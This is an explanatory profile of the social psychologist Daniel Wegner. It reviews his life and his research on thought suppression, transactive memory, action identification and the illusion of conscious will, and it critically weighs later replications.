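# Daniel Wegner: his career and research in social psychology

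## Who was Daniel Wegner, and how did his career run?

Daniel Merton Wegner (June 28, 1948 – July 5, 2013) was a Canadian-born American social psychologist who studied how people's thoughts relate to what they do. He taught at Trinity University in Texas, the University of Virginia and Harvard. FABBS's *In Memory Of…Daniel Wegner*, a tribute from a federation of behavioral science societies, divides his research into five lines. He is best known for his work on thought suppression, or deliberately trying not to think of something. In his most famous experiment, people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. He also described transactive memory, a memory system shared by people who each know some things and know who knows the rest. He and Robin Vallacher developed action identification theory, which deals with what people think they are doing when they act. His theory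 of apparent mental causation holds that the experience of will, the feeling that one's conscious thought caused one's action, is an inference rather than a direct perception of the cause. Late in his career he turned to mind perception, or how people judge whether something has a mind and what kind of mind it has.

### From Calgary to Harvard

Wegner, an only child, was born in Calgary, Alberta, and grew up in the Lansing area of Michigan. His father, a Baptist minister, died when Wegner was 8. His mother taught piano, so she started work when he finished school. Thalia Wheatley, later his doctoral student, wrote in Scientific American's *The Life of Dan Wegner* that he spent those afternoons alone in the basement with a stack of the magazine, building devices from its column for amateur scientists. He set off a stink bomb in the house, spilled mercury and hit a bus with a grapefruit from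 a homemade cannon.

Wegner went to Michigan State University to study physics and switched to psychology in 1969, in his third year. Accounts of his reason differ. The Harvard Gazette's *Free will hunting* (2000) describes the switch as an anti-war statement, a way of honoring the human mind rather than doing work that might help destroy it. Daniel Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist and a close friend for thirty years, wrote in the Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Daniel M. Wegner* that Wegner had discovered he liked building theories even more than building machines. Both may be true, though the Gazette's writer had interviewed Wegner.

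He stayed at Michigan State for his doctorate and finished it in 1974 as the first PhD student of the social psychologist William Crano. He had also been Crano's teaching assistant for an introductory course of 650 students, held in a hall with a large stuffed polar bear in the lobby. A few months before Wegner died, the two men wondered whether the bear had influenced his later choice of subject, but they could not decide.

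Trinity University, in San Antonio, hired Wegner as an assistant professor in 1974. He became a full professor in 1985 and chaired the psychology department. During his years at Trinity, he did most of his work on action identification and began his work on shared memory and unwanted thoughts. In 1990 he moved to the University of Virginia, where he held the William R. Kenan Jr. chair. Timothy Wilson, a colleague there, remembered asking him one Monday about his weekend and learning he had written an entire grant proposal since Friday. The proposal set out his theory of why mental control backfires. He had already run several of the experiments and worked out the argument in his head. The National Institute of Mental Health funded the proposal in the first round of review.

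Harvard appointed Wegner in 2000, and he became its John Lindsley Professor of Psychology in Memory of William James. About ten years later he learned that he had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, but he kept working. In the Harvard Gazette obituary *Daniel M. Wegner famous for ‘thought suppression’*, Gilbert recalled that about a month before Wegner died, he asked him for one word to describe the experience of dying. Wegner chose "fascinating." He died in Winchester, Massachusetts, on July 5, 2013, at 65. Two weeks earlier he had learned that Scientific American would print his last paper, written with his student Adrian Ward, on how internet search affects memory.

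### Action identification

Any act has many true descriptions. A woman moving a finger over a telephone is also dialing a number, ringing a friend, and perhaps patching up a quarrel. Low-level descriptions describe how an act is done, while high-level ones give its purpose or effect. The higher of two descriptions is the one that makes sense before "by". It makes sense to say that she rings her friend by moving her finger, but not that she moves her finger by ringing her friend.

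In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) stated the theory as three principles. First, people guide an action by whichever description of it is most prominent in their minds. Second, when both a higher and a lower description are available, people tend to move to the higher one, because it gives them more information about what they are bringing about. Third, if they cannot keep the action going at that level, they drop to a lower one. For example, someone who seldom cooks sets out to "cook a meal" but is soon thinking about where the kettle is.

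Wegner and Vallacher were interested in how people return from the details of an act to a high-level meaning. A person absorbed in the details loses sight of the act's original meaning and may then adopt a different one. They had seen this happen with weddings. In telephone interviews, people a month away from marrying described it largely as "expressing my love." People due to marry the next day talked of hiring a photographer and getting a special outfit. A month after the wedding, a new high-level description, "getting problems," had become more common.

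The interviews showed a sequence but could not show that one stage caused the next, so the team ran two experiments with Trinity students. In the first, 61 students listed either the details of going to college or its consequences, then read a fake news report saying either that college improves one's sex life or that it impairs it. Those who had listed details believed the report more, whichever version they read. Another possible explanation was that students who had listed consequences may have felt committed to their own list and so resisted a new item.

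In the second experiment, which used no lists, forty students who drank coffee daily each received a cup of it, supposedly for a study of its physiological effects. The coffee was actually decaffeinated. Some drank from an ordinary cup. Others got a cup fastened to the top of a tin can full of rocks, about 20 centimeters high and half a kilogram in weight, which the experimenter passed off as safer near electrical equipment. This cup was meant to make students focus on the mechanics of drinking. Each student then filled in a slanted questionnaire whose items all suggested either that coffee makes people seek stimulation or that it makes them avoid it. Finally, the students listened to music through headphones and set the volume themselves, while the experimenter secretly noted the setting on a scale from 1 to 7.

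| What the questionnaire suggested | Mean volume, ordinary cup | Mean volume, unwieldy cup |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee makes people seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| Coffee makes people avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

Students with the awkward cup turned the music up or down as the questionnaire had hinted, while students with the ordinary cup did not. The statistical interaction between cup and questionnaire was significant (p < .01, meaning that chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a hundred times). But each group had only 8 to 13 members, and one of the two comparisons between cups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The ordinary-cup drinkers also leaned against the suggestion by almost a full point. Wegner and colleagues reported that difference as not significant, but it accounts for a good part of the interaction. The experiment is ingenious,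 but it is weak support for a general theory of action.

Even so, they drew on it to argue that telling heavy smokers they are killing themselves seldom works, because a practiced habit already has a settled high-level meaning that leaves no room for a new one. They suggested that smokers might first have to attend to the details of the habit, but neither experiment tested this.

### Bumblers, pointers and a puppet

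The coffee cup is typical of how Wegner worked. Wheatley wrote that for him science began with noticing something in plain sight and asking why it was so. Gilbert said that most researchers find problems and work hard to solve them, while Wegner invented problems and thought solving them was the easy part. Adam Waytz, another psychologist of mind perception, wrote in Scientific American's *In Memoriam* that Wegner seemed to draw many theories from intuitions about daily life, and that his intuitions, unlike other people's, were both surprising and generally right. These accounts agree closely on his habits of work, but they come from grieving friends, and whether his intuitions were generally right has to be judged from the experiments.

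Wheatley's best example is a study in which participants worked a red-haired puppet called Little Ap, named after the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, while an interviewer questioned them and the puppet in turn. After some minutes the interviewer asked the participant to describe the worst lie they had ever told, then immediately asked the puppet whether that was really the worst. Wheatley says participants invariably had the eerie sensation of seeing the puppet shake its head, even though their own hands were moving it. The underlying question was whether an action can be separated from the intention to perform it. Wheatley tells the story from memory and gives no figures, so it is better evidence of Wegner's method than of any effect.

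Wegner defended this style of research in *The Premature Demise of the Solo Experiment* (1992). He began with a theory he said he had formed at age 11, after many mishaps of his own, that people are either bumblers, who try to do things and occasionally succeed, or pointers, who only point out the bumblers' mistakes. He counted himself a bumbler, but he had come to think that anyone can slip from one role into the other and that science needs both. He found the same idea in William James, who had separated the duty to find truth from the duty to avoid error. Wegner wrote that unlimited credulity leaves a field with many incompatible truths, while unlimited skepticism leaves it with nothing to believe.

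Wegner objected to the leading journals' new habit of refusing papers that reported only one experiment. Psychologists conventionally accepted a result if chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. Requiring two such results lowered that threshold to one in four hundred. Wegner thought the burden too great. Researchers would spend months repeating their own findings, but readers would be indifferent to these repetitions and far more impressed by somebody else's. Researchers would also choose safe ideas over bold ones and have no time to follow up a colleague's discovery. He had first sent the argument round by e-mail, and 30 of the 33 colleagues who replied warmly agreed. He admitted that he had made the essay one-sided on purpose to counter prevailing practice, and he accepted that a real flaw in a first experiment justifies a second.

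Some parts of the essay have held up better than others. From about 2011, psychologists found that many published results in their field did not recur when other laboratories repeated the experiments. The Replication Index blog post *The Demise of the Solo Experiment* treats Wegner's essay as a record of the attitudes behind that failure. It cites his cheerful remark that a second experiment often proves harder than the first, since the first had luck on its side. It also quotes his list of tricks for getting round the journals' rule, such as splitting one experiment and reporting it as several, and treats the list as almost a confession. That is harsh, since Wegner was complaining about what the rule drove people to do. The critic partly agrees with him about the rule, arguing that demanding more studies did not help because researchers found ways to get significant results repeatedly, even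 for false claims.

Wegner believed that wrong findings would disappear without much intervention, either because other researchers would report that they could not get the effect, or because those who failed "just didn't publish" and the line of research died out. The gap in his argument is that an unpublished failure leaves the original claim unchallenged in print. By 2013 he was putting more weight on replication. *Six Guidelines for Interesting Research*, which he wrote with his former student Kurt Gray, treats replicability as necessary but not sufficient for good psychology.

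### Collaborators and honors

Wegner seldom worked alone. He met Vallacher in 1970, when both were graduate students at Michigan State, and they wrote *Implicit Psychology* (1977) and *A Theory of Action Identification* (1985) together. David Schneider co-wrote the paper on the first white bear experiments, published in 1987. Toni Giuliano, whom Wegner married, helped introduce transactive memory in a 1985 chapter. Wheatley studied with him at Virginia, and they wrote *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), on the experience of will. At Harvard, Gray worked with him on mind perception and finished his doctorate in 2010. Academic Tree's *Daniel Wegner*, a genealogy of researchers and their students, dates Ward's doctorate to 2013. It also lists papers Ward wrote with Wegner on search engines, on moments when the mind goes blank, and on why people credit victims of harm with more of a mind.

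Gray has since done the most to extend the work. He finished *The Mind Club*, the book he and Wegner had been writing, which came out in 2016. In 2019, while at the University of North Carolina, he founded a center on moral disagreement, according to a profile by LaFaro (2024). He moved to Ohio State University in 2025, the year he published *Outraged*, a book on why people fight about morality and politics. According to Ohio State's *Gray receives SESP Career Trajectory Award* (2025), he now also studies the moral expertise of large language models. The *Papers* list of the Deepest Beliefs Lab, which he directs, includes a 2025 handbook chapter on the psychology of robots and artificial intelligence.

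Counts of Wegner's publications differ because people counted different things. The Harvard obituary lists four academic books, one introductory textbook and nearly 150 articles and chapters. Wheatley counts seven books and over 100 articles, without mentioning chapters. Based on the list FABBS compiled, Wheatley's seven books are probably the four Wegner wrote or co-wrote, the textbook with Gilbert and Daniel Schacter, and two volumes he co-edited. *The Mind Club* came out too late for either count.

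Wegner received most of his major awards in 2011. Behavioral Scientist's *Daniel M. Wegner* lists three from that year: the William James Fellow Award of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), the Distinguished Scientific Contribution Award of the American Psychological Association, and the Distinguished Scientist Award of the Society of Experimental Social Psychology. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences also elected him that year, and the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gave him its Donald T. Campbell Award in 2012. The APS's *2011 William James Fellow Award* citation and the Academy's *Daniel Merton Wegner* credit him with the same four lines of work, but neither mentions mind perception, his newest research area.

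After Wegner's death, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) renamed its annual prize for theory after him. In SPSP's announcement, *Daniel M. Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize*, Gilbert said that Wegner respected data but valued new ways of thinking about old problems above all else. SPSP was still inviting nominations in 2026. Its criteria, published in *Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize*, allow a paper to win before much evidence supports it, even if later evidence might refute it.

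## What did he find about unwanted thoughts and shared memory?

Wegner began two lines of research at Trinity, one on thoughts that people cannot get rid of and the other on knowledge that people never learn because someone close to them already has it.

### The white bear experiments

The polar bear example comes from Dostoyevsky, who wrote in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863) that anyone trying not to think of a polar bear would think of it constantly. Harvard's page on Wegner's work in this area, *Thought Suppression*, credits Dostoyevsky with the original question. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues tested the idea in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987).

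Thirty-four students each spoke their stream of thought into a tape recorder. For five minutes they tried not to think of a white bear, and for another five they tried to think of one. Half of them did the two tasks in the reverse order. In both periods they rang a bell whenever they said "white bear" or thought of one.

People told not to think of the bear tend to mention it about once a minute, according to the Harvard page. When the students were supposed to think of it, those who had begun by suppressing the thought reported about 22 thoughts of the bear, compared with about 16 for those who had started by thinking of it. These totals count bells, spoken mentions and occasions when a student did both. The increase after suppression is called the rebound effect.

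The design was flawed because one group's "think of it" period came at the start of the session and the other's came after five minutes of a different task. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) points out that such a comparison mixes the effect of suppression with the effect of order. Fatigue would probably have lowered the later count, but practice at noticing and reporting bears could have raised it. Many later experiments avoided the problem by having both groups think of the target in the second period.

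In a second experiment, the researchers told some of the suppressing students to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. These students showed a weaker rebound. Wegner and colleagues reasoned that people without such an instruction distract themselves with whatever is at hand, such as the lamp, the computer or their plans for the evening. Each distraction becomes linked to the bear and later serves as a reminder of it. Students who always thought of the Volkswagen would link the bear only to that, and they would be unlikely to see a red Volkswagen in the room.

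### Ironic process theory

Wegner set out ironic process theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) to explain why people sometimes fail even while they are trying to suppress a thought. Reminders can explain why a thought returns afterward, but not this immediate failure.

Wegner described two mental processes that begin when someone tries not to think of a white bear. The operating process is a conscious, effortful search for other things to think about. The monitoring process is an automatic, unconscious check for signs of failure, in this case thoughts of a white bear, and it restarts the search when it finds one. Usually this works well, because the search fills the mind while the check stays in the background. In *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, Wegner (2009) credited the same kind of monitoring with preventing most blunders.

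Checking for an unwanted thought also keeps it easy to bring to mind. The search needs much more attention than the check, so cognitive load weakens the search and leaves the check running. In *When the Antidote is the Poison*, a short restatement from 1997, Wegner argued that under stress, distraction or time pressure the check can overpower the search and produce the state of mind the person wanted to avoid. The theory also gives a second explanation of the rebound effect. When people stop trying to suppress a thought, the search ends, but the thought still comes to mind easily.

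The theory makes a prediction that the reminder account does not. People with attention to spare should mostly succeed at suppressing a thought. Under load, they should fail at once and think of the forbidden thing more than people who are trying to think of it. This is because people concentrating on a bear also have an automatic check, which searches for thoughts of anything else, so load should make their minds wander.

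In *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992), Wegner and Ralph Erber gave people a target word to suppress or to concentrate on, then read out other words and asked for an association to each. With no time pressure, people suppressing the target said it less often than people concentrating on it. When they had to answer fast, the people suppressing it said it more often. Wegner found the same kind of reversal outside thought suppression. In one study, people trying to fall asleep as quickly as possible took longer than people trying to stay awake.

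### What the combined studies show

Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, had found a rebound effect but no immediate enhancement. Wang and colleagues suspected that the analyses found no enhancement because they had not separated experiments with cognitive load from those without it. The team pooled 31 studies that compared people suppressing a thought with people concentrating on it. The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets. A positive number means the suppressors had the thought more.

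| When researchers measured the thought | Without load | With load |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | +0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) |
| After suppression | +0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) | +0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) |

The top row fits Wegner's prediction. The large negative figure is not very surprising, since it shows only that people avoiding a thought have it less than people pursuing it. The positive figure is more impressive, but it comes from few experiments. Wang and colleagues name four papers that found immediate enhancement under load, and Wegner co-wrote two of them. These studies mostly used indirect measures, such as reaction times, and the one study that relied on people's own reports did not find the effect. People may underreport thoughts they were told not to have. A word may also come to mind quickly without the person thinking about it more. Niczyporuk (2025) notes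 in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* that indirect measures often fail to match reported thoughts.

The evidence for the rebound effect, in the bottom row, is weaker than the evidence for Wegner's later prediction about load, even though rebound made the white bear famous. Wang and colleagues concluded that rebound occurs with or without load, and their overall estimate was 0.19. But the figure under load comes from only three results, and its interval is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. Small studies with striking results are also more likely to be published. When Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the overall rebound effect was no longer statistically significant, though they warned that the correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. Niczyporuk calculates that the effect ran in the opposite direction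 in 46% of their comparisons.

The results also have other explanations. People may think of the bear because they resent being told not to, which psychologists call reactance. *Taming the white bear*, a set of experiments from 2023, found that suppression worked better when the researchers reduced reactance. It also suggested that people who give themselves permission to think a forbidden thought may manage to suppress it even under load. People may also notice the bear coming to mind despite their efforts and infer that they must want to think about it.

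In *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024) object to the original instructions. "Try not to think" does not tell participants whether to blank the mind, find a substitute or daydream, and asking them to ring a bell "every time" the bear comes to mind suggests that it will. They also argue that the load experiments made people switch between tasks, which could itself disrupt suppression. This alternative is reasonable, but they did not test it in their paper, which is an opinion article. Their objection to the instructions also matters less for everyday life, where nobody tells people how to suppress a thought.

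### Is suppression harmful?

Wegner also made claims about thought suppression outside the laboratory. The Harvard page suggests that people may become obsessed with a thought because they first tried to suppress it. Much of the evidence comes from the White Bear Suppression Inventory, a questionnaire that Wegner and Sophia Zanakos published in 1994. High scores are associated with depression, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder and many other problems. But Niczyporuk explains that only some of the items are about trying to suppress thoughts, while others are about having unwanted thoughts. Studies that score the two kinds of item separately generally link psychological problems to the unwanted thoughts rather than to attempts to suppress them. The questionnaire may mostly identify people who try to suppress thoughts and fail.

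A direct test is to ask people to suppress upsetting thoughts and see whether they get worse. Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, did this online with 120 adults from 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants listed events they feared, along with neutral and hopeful ones, and gave each a cue word. Over three days, 61 of them practiced suppressing fears and 59 practiced suppressing neutral events. They looked at a cue for four seconds, recognized the event it stood for, and then kept any further thought or image of it out of mind. They did this 36 times for each event.

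Immediately after the training, participants remembered fewer details of the events they had suppressed than of events they had left alone. Six of the 61 who suppressed fears found those fears more vivid than before, but five found fears they had not suppressed more vivid. The group that suppressed fears improved more than the other group on a combined measure of mental health, though the difference was barely significant (p = .045). The most anxious people benefited most. After three months, the extra forgetting had gone and the two groups no longer differed on the combined measure, but those who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before the training. The results for people with probable post-traumatic stress disorder were encouraging but came from only 11 participants.

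Ironic process theory can explain much of this. The participants had no second task to distract them, so Wegner would have expected suppression to work. He had also speculated that the effortful search might become more automatic with practice, and so less vulnerable to mental load. And Mamat and Anderson measured memory, vividness and mood, not how often the fears came to mind, which is how the white bear experiments measured rebound. The larger claim, that suppression breeds obsession, is harder to defend. If it were right, anxious people who practiced suppressing their worst fears for three days should have been among the most likely to get worse.

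The training grew out of the think/no-think task, which Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced in 2001. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of a pair and either recall the second or keep it out of mind. Later they try to recall all the second words, including some from pairs that did not appear in the middle stage. If they recall fewer of the suppressed words than of the words left alone, suppression has caused forgetting. The task measures forgetting rather than rebound, and people suppress several items for a few seconds each, while in the white bear experiments they suppressed one thought for several minutes. A person can have more trouble recalling a word on demand and still have unwanted thoughts return.

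Researchers disagree about how reliable even this forgetting effect is. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025) pooled 500 effects from 120 studies and found a small to moderate effect, between about 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations. In tests that used the original cue, people recalled about 6% fewer of the suppressed items. But *Suppression-induced forgetting* (Wiechert and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered online replication with 150 people, found practically no effect (0.03). In *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up* (Wolsink, Jacob and Merz, 2026), 80 people tested in the laboratory recalled 87% of the suppressed words and 89% of those left alone. The difference was statistically significant, but a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, slightly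 favored no effect.

Kevin van Schie presented a larger test, a multisite replication, in Barcelona on May 29, 2026. APS's *Forgetting By Design* (2026) summarizes four talks from the symposium together and concludes that memory suppression "can be observed" but depends on context. It gives no figures for the replication.

### Transactive memory

Transactive memory needs at least two people. Wegner, Giuliano and Paula Hertel described it in *Cognitive Interdependence in Close Relationships* (1985). They argued that a couple can know more together than either partner does alone, if each has a rough idea of what the other knows.

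Suppose Ana happens to be at home when an engineer comes to fix the broken boiler she shares with her partner, Ben. From then on, both treat the boiler as her subject. Couples also assign subjects by agreement or existing expertise. When the engineer phones a month later with advice about the pressure valve, Ben answers, but he passes the message to Ana and makes no effort to remember it. Ana stores the advice, while Ben stores only a label, "boiler," and a location, "ask Ana."

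Next winter the heating fails while Ana is out, and Ben calls her. She remembers the advice about the valve but not when the engineer last came, except that it was the day they missed a concert. Ben remembers the date of the concert, so together they work out when the engineer came, which neither could have recalled alone. The arrangement saves effort, but if the couple separate, Ben loses access to everything he had left Ana to remember, and he may not know how much that was.

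Wegner, Erber and Paula Raymond tested the idea in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991). They recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. Some people worked with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied, without talking, 64 statements on subjects such as food, history and science, and then each person separately wrote down what they remembered. The researchers counted the items each pair had recalled between them.

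Real couples recalled about 31 items and pairs of strangers about 28. The experimenters told other pairs how to divide the work, for example by having one person remember food and the other history. Strangers given these assignments recalled about 30 items, slightly more than strangers without them. Real couples given assignments recalled only about 24, probably because the assignments interfered with a division of labor they already had.

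That drop is the best evidence in the experiment. Being more relaxed together could explain why couples did better than strangers, but not why the instructions made only couples worse. Because partners could not talk while studying and were tested apart, the experiment bears on how couples divide up new information but provides little evidence about how they retrieve it together, as Ana and Ben did.

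### Search engines as memory partners

In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner reported four experiments and argued that people had begun to treat the internet as a partner in transactive memory.

In the first experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colors in which words appeared on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colors of words connected to computers and search engines, which suggested that not knowing an answer had made them think of looking it up. In another experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer that they believed would either save or erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more. In the last, people saw a message after each statement saying it had been saved in one of six folders, with names such as "Facts" and "Data." They recalled the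 right folder about 49% of the time and the statement itself about 23% of the time. Sparrow and colleagues took this to mean that people remember where to find information better than the information itself, as Ben did with the boiler. But the comparison is unfair, because six folder names are far easier to remember than a long list of facts.

For *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments. Thirteen replicated, but the color-naming experiment did not. This undermines the evidence that hard questions automatically bring search engines to mind, but the team did not repeat the experiments on saved and erased information.

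Later work gives those experiments some support. In *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well Than Deleted Information, if the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable* (2021), Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found that people remembered saved information less well only when they had reason to trust the computer to keep it. In an earlier study, *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Storm and Sean Stone found that saving one file before studying another helped people remember the second. Both results make sense if people treat a computer as a memory partner, since it is reasonable to rely on a partner only if it is dependable.

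In *How Google Is Changing Your Brain* (December 2013), Wegner's last article, he and Ward argued that the internet was taking over a role that friends and family used to fill and that, unlike a human partner, it was always available and seemed to know nearly everything. They also described experiments in which people who had just looked up answers online rated their own memory and intelligence more highly. In Ward's follow-up, *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (2021), people who had used Google to answer questions predicted that they would do better on a later test without it, as if they had known the answers all along.

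## Why did he call conscious will an illusion?

Wegner's central claim was that if the mind only infers the experience of will from a thought followed by an act, that experience does not prove the thought caused the act. This is narrower than the title of his 2002 book, *The Illusion of Conscious Will*, which sounds like a denial that people ever do things because they decided to. In *The mind's best trick* (2003), a short account of the theory, he asked whether this means that conscious thought does not cause action. He answered, "It does not mean this at all," and left the question to experiments.

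Wegner was sometimes less careful and made a much stronger claim. In their 1999 paper, he and Wheatley wrote that "the real causes of human action are unconscious" and called it an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions. Most of the dispute over the book is about whether his evidence supports this claim.

### The theory of apparent mental causation

Wegner started from an idea of the philosopher David Hume. People who watch one billiard ball strike another see the first ball arrive and the second roll away, and they infer, rather than see, that the first made the second move. Wegner thought people infer in the same way that their thoughts cause their actions. But one event can regularly follow another because a third thing produces both, as the Earth's rotation produces day and night. An unconscious process could likewise produce both the thought of an act and the act.

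Wegner and Wheatley asked readers to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day, thinking that a certain branch is about to move, and then seeing it move. If this happened again, readers would start to feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley argued that people are in much the same position with their own limbs. The feeling of moving the branch would disappear if the branch moved before the thought, if something else moved instead, or if a lumberjack were shaking the tree. The theory's three conditions come from these three cases.

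The condition of priority is that the thought must come just before the act. Suppose a woman thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and then does it at a dinner party some days later without thinking of it again. According to the theory, she would hardly feel that she had willed it. Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the longest possible gap between thought and act was about 3 seconds, when the mind tends to wander, or 30 seconds, about as long as people can remember something without rehearsing it.

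Consistency means that the thought must match the act. Someone who flips a light switch while thinking about dinner feels less will than someone who was thinking about the light. This could explain dowsing, in which people search for water with a forked stick. Small wrist movements make the stick swing in ways that are hard to predict, so dowsers have no thought that matches the movement and credit it to an outside force. This principle also suggests that people should feel more will when they succeed than when they fail, because they usually picture success beforehand.

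Exclusivity means that no other cause is apparent. A person who flips a switch and sees someone at the far door flipping another one will be less sure who turned on the light. The other cause can also be internal. People who think of eating a bag of chips and then eat it may feel little sense of having willed it if they know they can never resist chips.

### The I Spy experiment

If the theory is right, experimenters should be able to make people feel that they willed something another person did. Wegner and Wheatley tried this with a device based on the Ouija board.

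Each of 51 University of Virginia students sat across a small table from a confederate, who worked for the experimenters but posed as another participant. Both rested their fingertips on a 12-centimeter square board mounted on a computer mouse. Together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*. About every 30 seconds they heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. After each stop, the student marked a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop," and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

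The students also heard words through their headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction, and believed that their partner was hearing different ones. The confederate was actually hearing instructions. On four trials, the instructions were to steer the cursor to a particular object, such as a plastic swan, and stop there. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Each student was meant to have one forced stop at each interval, always on a different object. On the other trials, the confederate let the student choose where to stop.

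On average, the students rated the forced stops as 52% intended. Ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after, as the priority condition predicts. Wegner and Wheatley showed the four averages only in a graph, but the philosopher Eddy Nahmias, in *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005), describes an increase from about 45% to about 60%.

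The effect was modest and the data were incomplete. The confederate often could not force the stop, because the cursor was too far from the object or already passing it. The researchers had to drop those trials, which left 27 to 40 usable ratings at each interval, and only eight students had ratings at all four intervals. The result just passed the usual test of significance (p < .05).

The ratings are also hard to interpret. When the students were free to stop where they liked, they rated their stops as only 56% intended. Wegner and Wheatley noted that the best-timed forced stops scored in the same range. But students would also be expected to give ratings near 50% if they were sharing the credit with a partner whose hand was on the same board.

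A more basic objection is that the students were moving the board, even though they did not stop the cursor on the swan by themselves. They may have correctly felt that they were taking part in a joint movement but overestimated their share of it. That would be a smaller mistake than feeling they had willed something they did not do at all.

Wegner and Wheatley had anticipated part of this problem. They checked the free trials to see whether hearing an object's name drew students toward it. The cursor stopped an average of 7.60 centimeters from an object the student had just heard named, and 7.83 centimeters away when the word named something not in the picture. The difference was not significant, so hearing "swan" does not seem to bring the cursor to the swan. But this check did not cover what students did once their partner began steering there. In interviews afterward, the researchers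 learned that students had often searched the picture for the objects they heard named. A student who has just spotted the swan and feels the board heading for it might help it along, or at least stop resisting, and would then be partly right to call the stop intended.

Later experiments by Wegner and his colleagues avoided the shared board. In one that Nahmias describes, participants looked in a mirror at another person's arms, positioned to look like their own. They felt more control over the hands when they heard a matching instruction, such as "make the OK sign", just before the hands moved than when the instruction did not match. The participants were not moving anything, so joint movement cannot explain the difference. But the difference was only about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and the average rating stayed below 3. Nahmias points out that participants who heard matching instructions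 still did not feel that they had controlled the movement; their feeling that they had not was only slightly weaker.

In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues extended the idea to effects on other people. People led to think evil thoughts about someone were more likely to believe they had harmed that person with a voodoo hex. Spectators who first thought positively about a basketball player's shooting were more likely to feel they had influenced his success. These experiments suggest that a thought beforehand can make people feel responsible for an event, but they provide less evidence about the ordinary feeling of moving one's own hand. No direct replication of I Spy seems to have been published, so the result still rests on the original 51 students and on related experiments from Wegner's own circle.

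### Crediting one's own act to someone else

Wegner also studied the opposite error, in which people do something but believe somebody else did it. He called this action projection. The puppet that seemed to shake its own head is a playful example, but he was mainly interested in a more serious one.

In facilitated communication, a facilitator steadies the typing hand of a client whose autism, cerebral palsy or other condition makes communication difficult. The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised the technique, and with it people who had never spoken seemed to produce sentences and even long reports. *Clever Hands* (2003), by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, reviews the studies that discredited it. In one, researchers used headphones to put different questions to the facilitator and the client, and the typed answers matched the questions the facilitator heard. Yet hundreds of facilitators sincerely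 believed that the words came from their clients.

Wegner and Valerie Fuller reproduced this confusion in the laboratory. They asked students to place their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys while a partner's fingers rested on top, and to answer questions by sensing the partner's unconscious muscle movements. The questions were easy, such as whether Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States. The partner was a confederate who heard none of them. Wegner and Wheatley report that the students answered 87% of the questions correctly and gave the partner 37% of the credit, although the partner had contributed nothing to the answers.

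To find out why participants answered correctly when they were trying only to follow someone else's fingers, Wegner and colleagues had 64 Harvard students sit alone and answer yes-or-no questions as randomly as they could. The students got 82% of the easy questions right, compared with 54% of the hard ones, so their knowledge affected their answers even when they tried to keep it out. They were mostly aware of this, since they guessed that they had answered 70% of all the questions correctly and the true figure was 74%. People can therefore produce intelligent answers without meaning to, but they do not normally credit those answers to somebody else unless another person could plausibly be responsible.

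*Clever Hands* takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse that in 1904 seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Its trainer leaned forward slightly when someone asked a question and straightened up when the horse reached the right number, which signaled it to stop. He continued to deny cueing the horse even after investigators explained to him how he did it.

This experiment is better evidence for Wegner's theory than I Spy is. The students had been tricked into thinking their partner could hear the questions, so their mistake was arguably a sensible conclusion from false information. That supports the theory, because if people directly felt themselves causing their own acts, a false belief about somebody else should not have made so much difference.

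### Does the evidence show that conscious thought does nothing?

*The Illusion of Conscious Will* collects many more cases in which people's feeling of will does not match what they do. During the nineteenth-century craze for spiritualism, people sat around tables that seemed to move by themselves. The physicist Michael Faraday put measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table and found that the sitters were pushing it. People with alien hand syndrome, which follows certain kinds of brain damage, see one of their hands do complicated things that they do not feel they willed. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced complex movements by stimulating patients' brains, and the patients said that he, not they, had made the movements.

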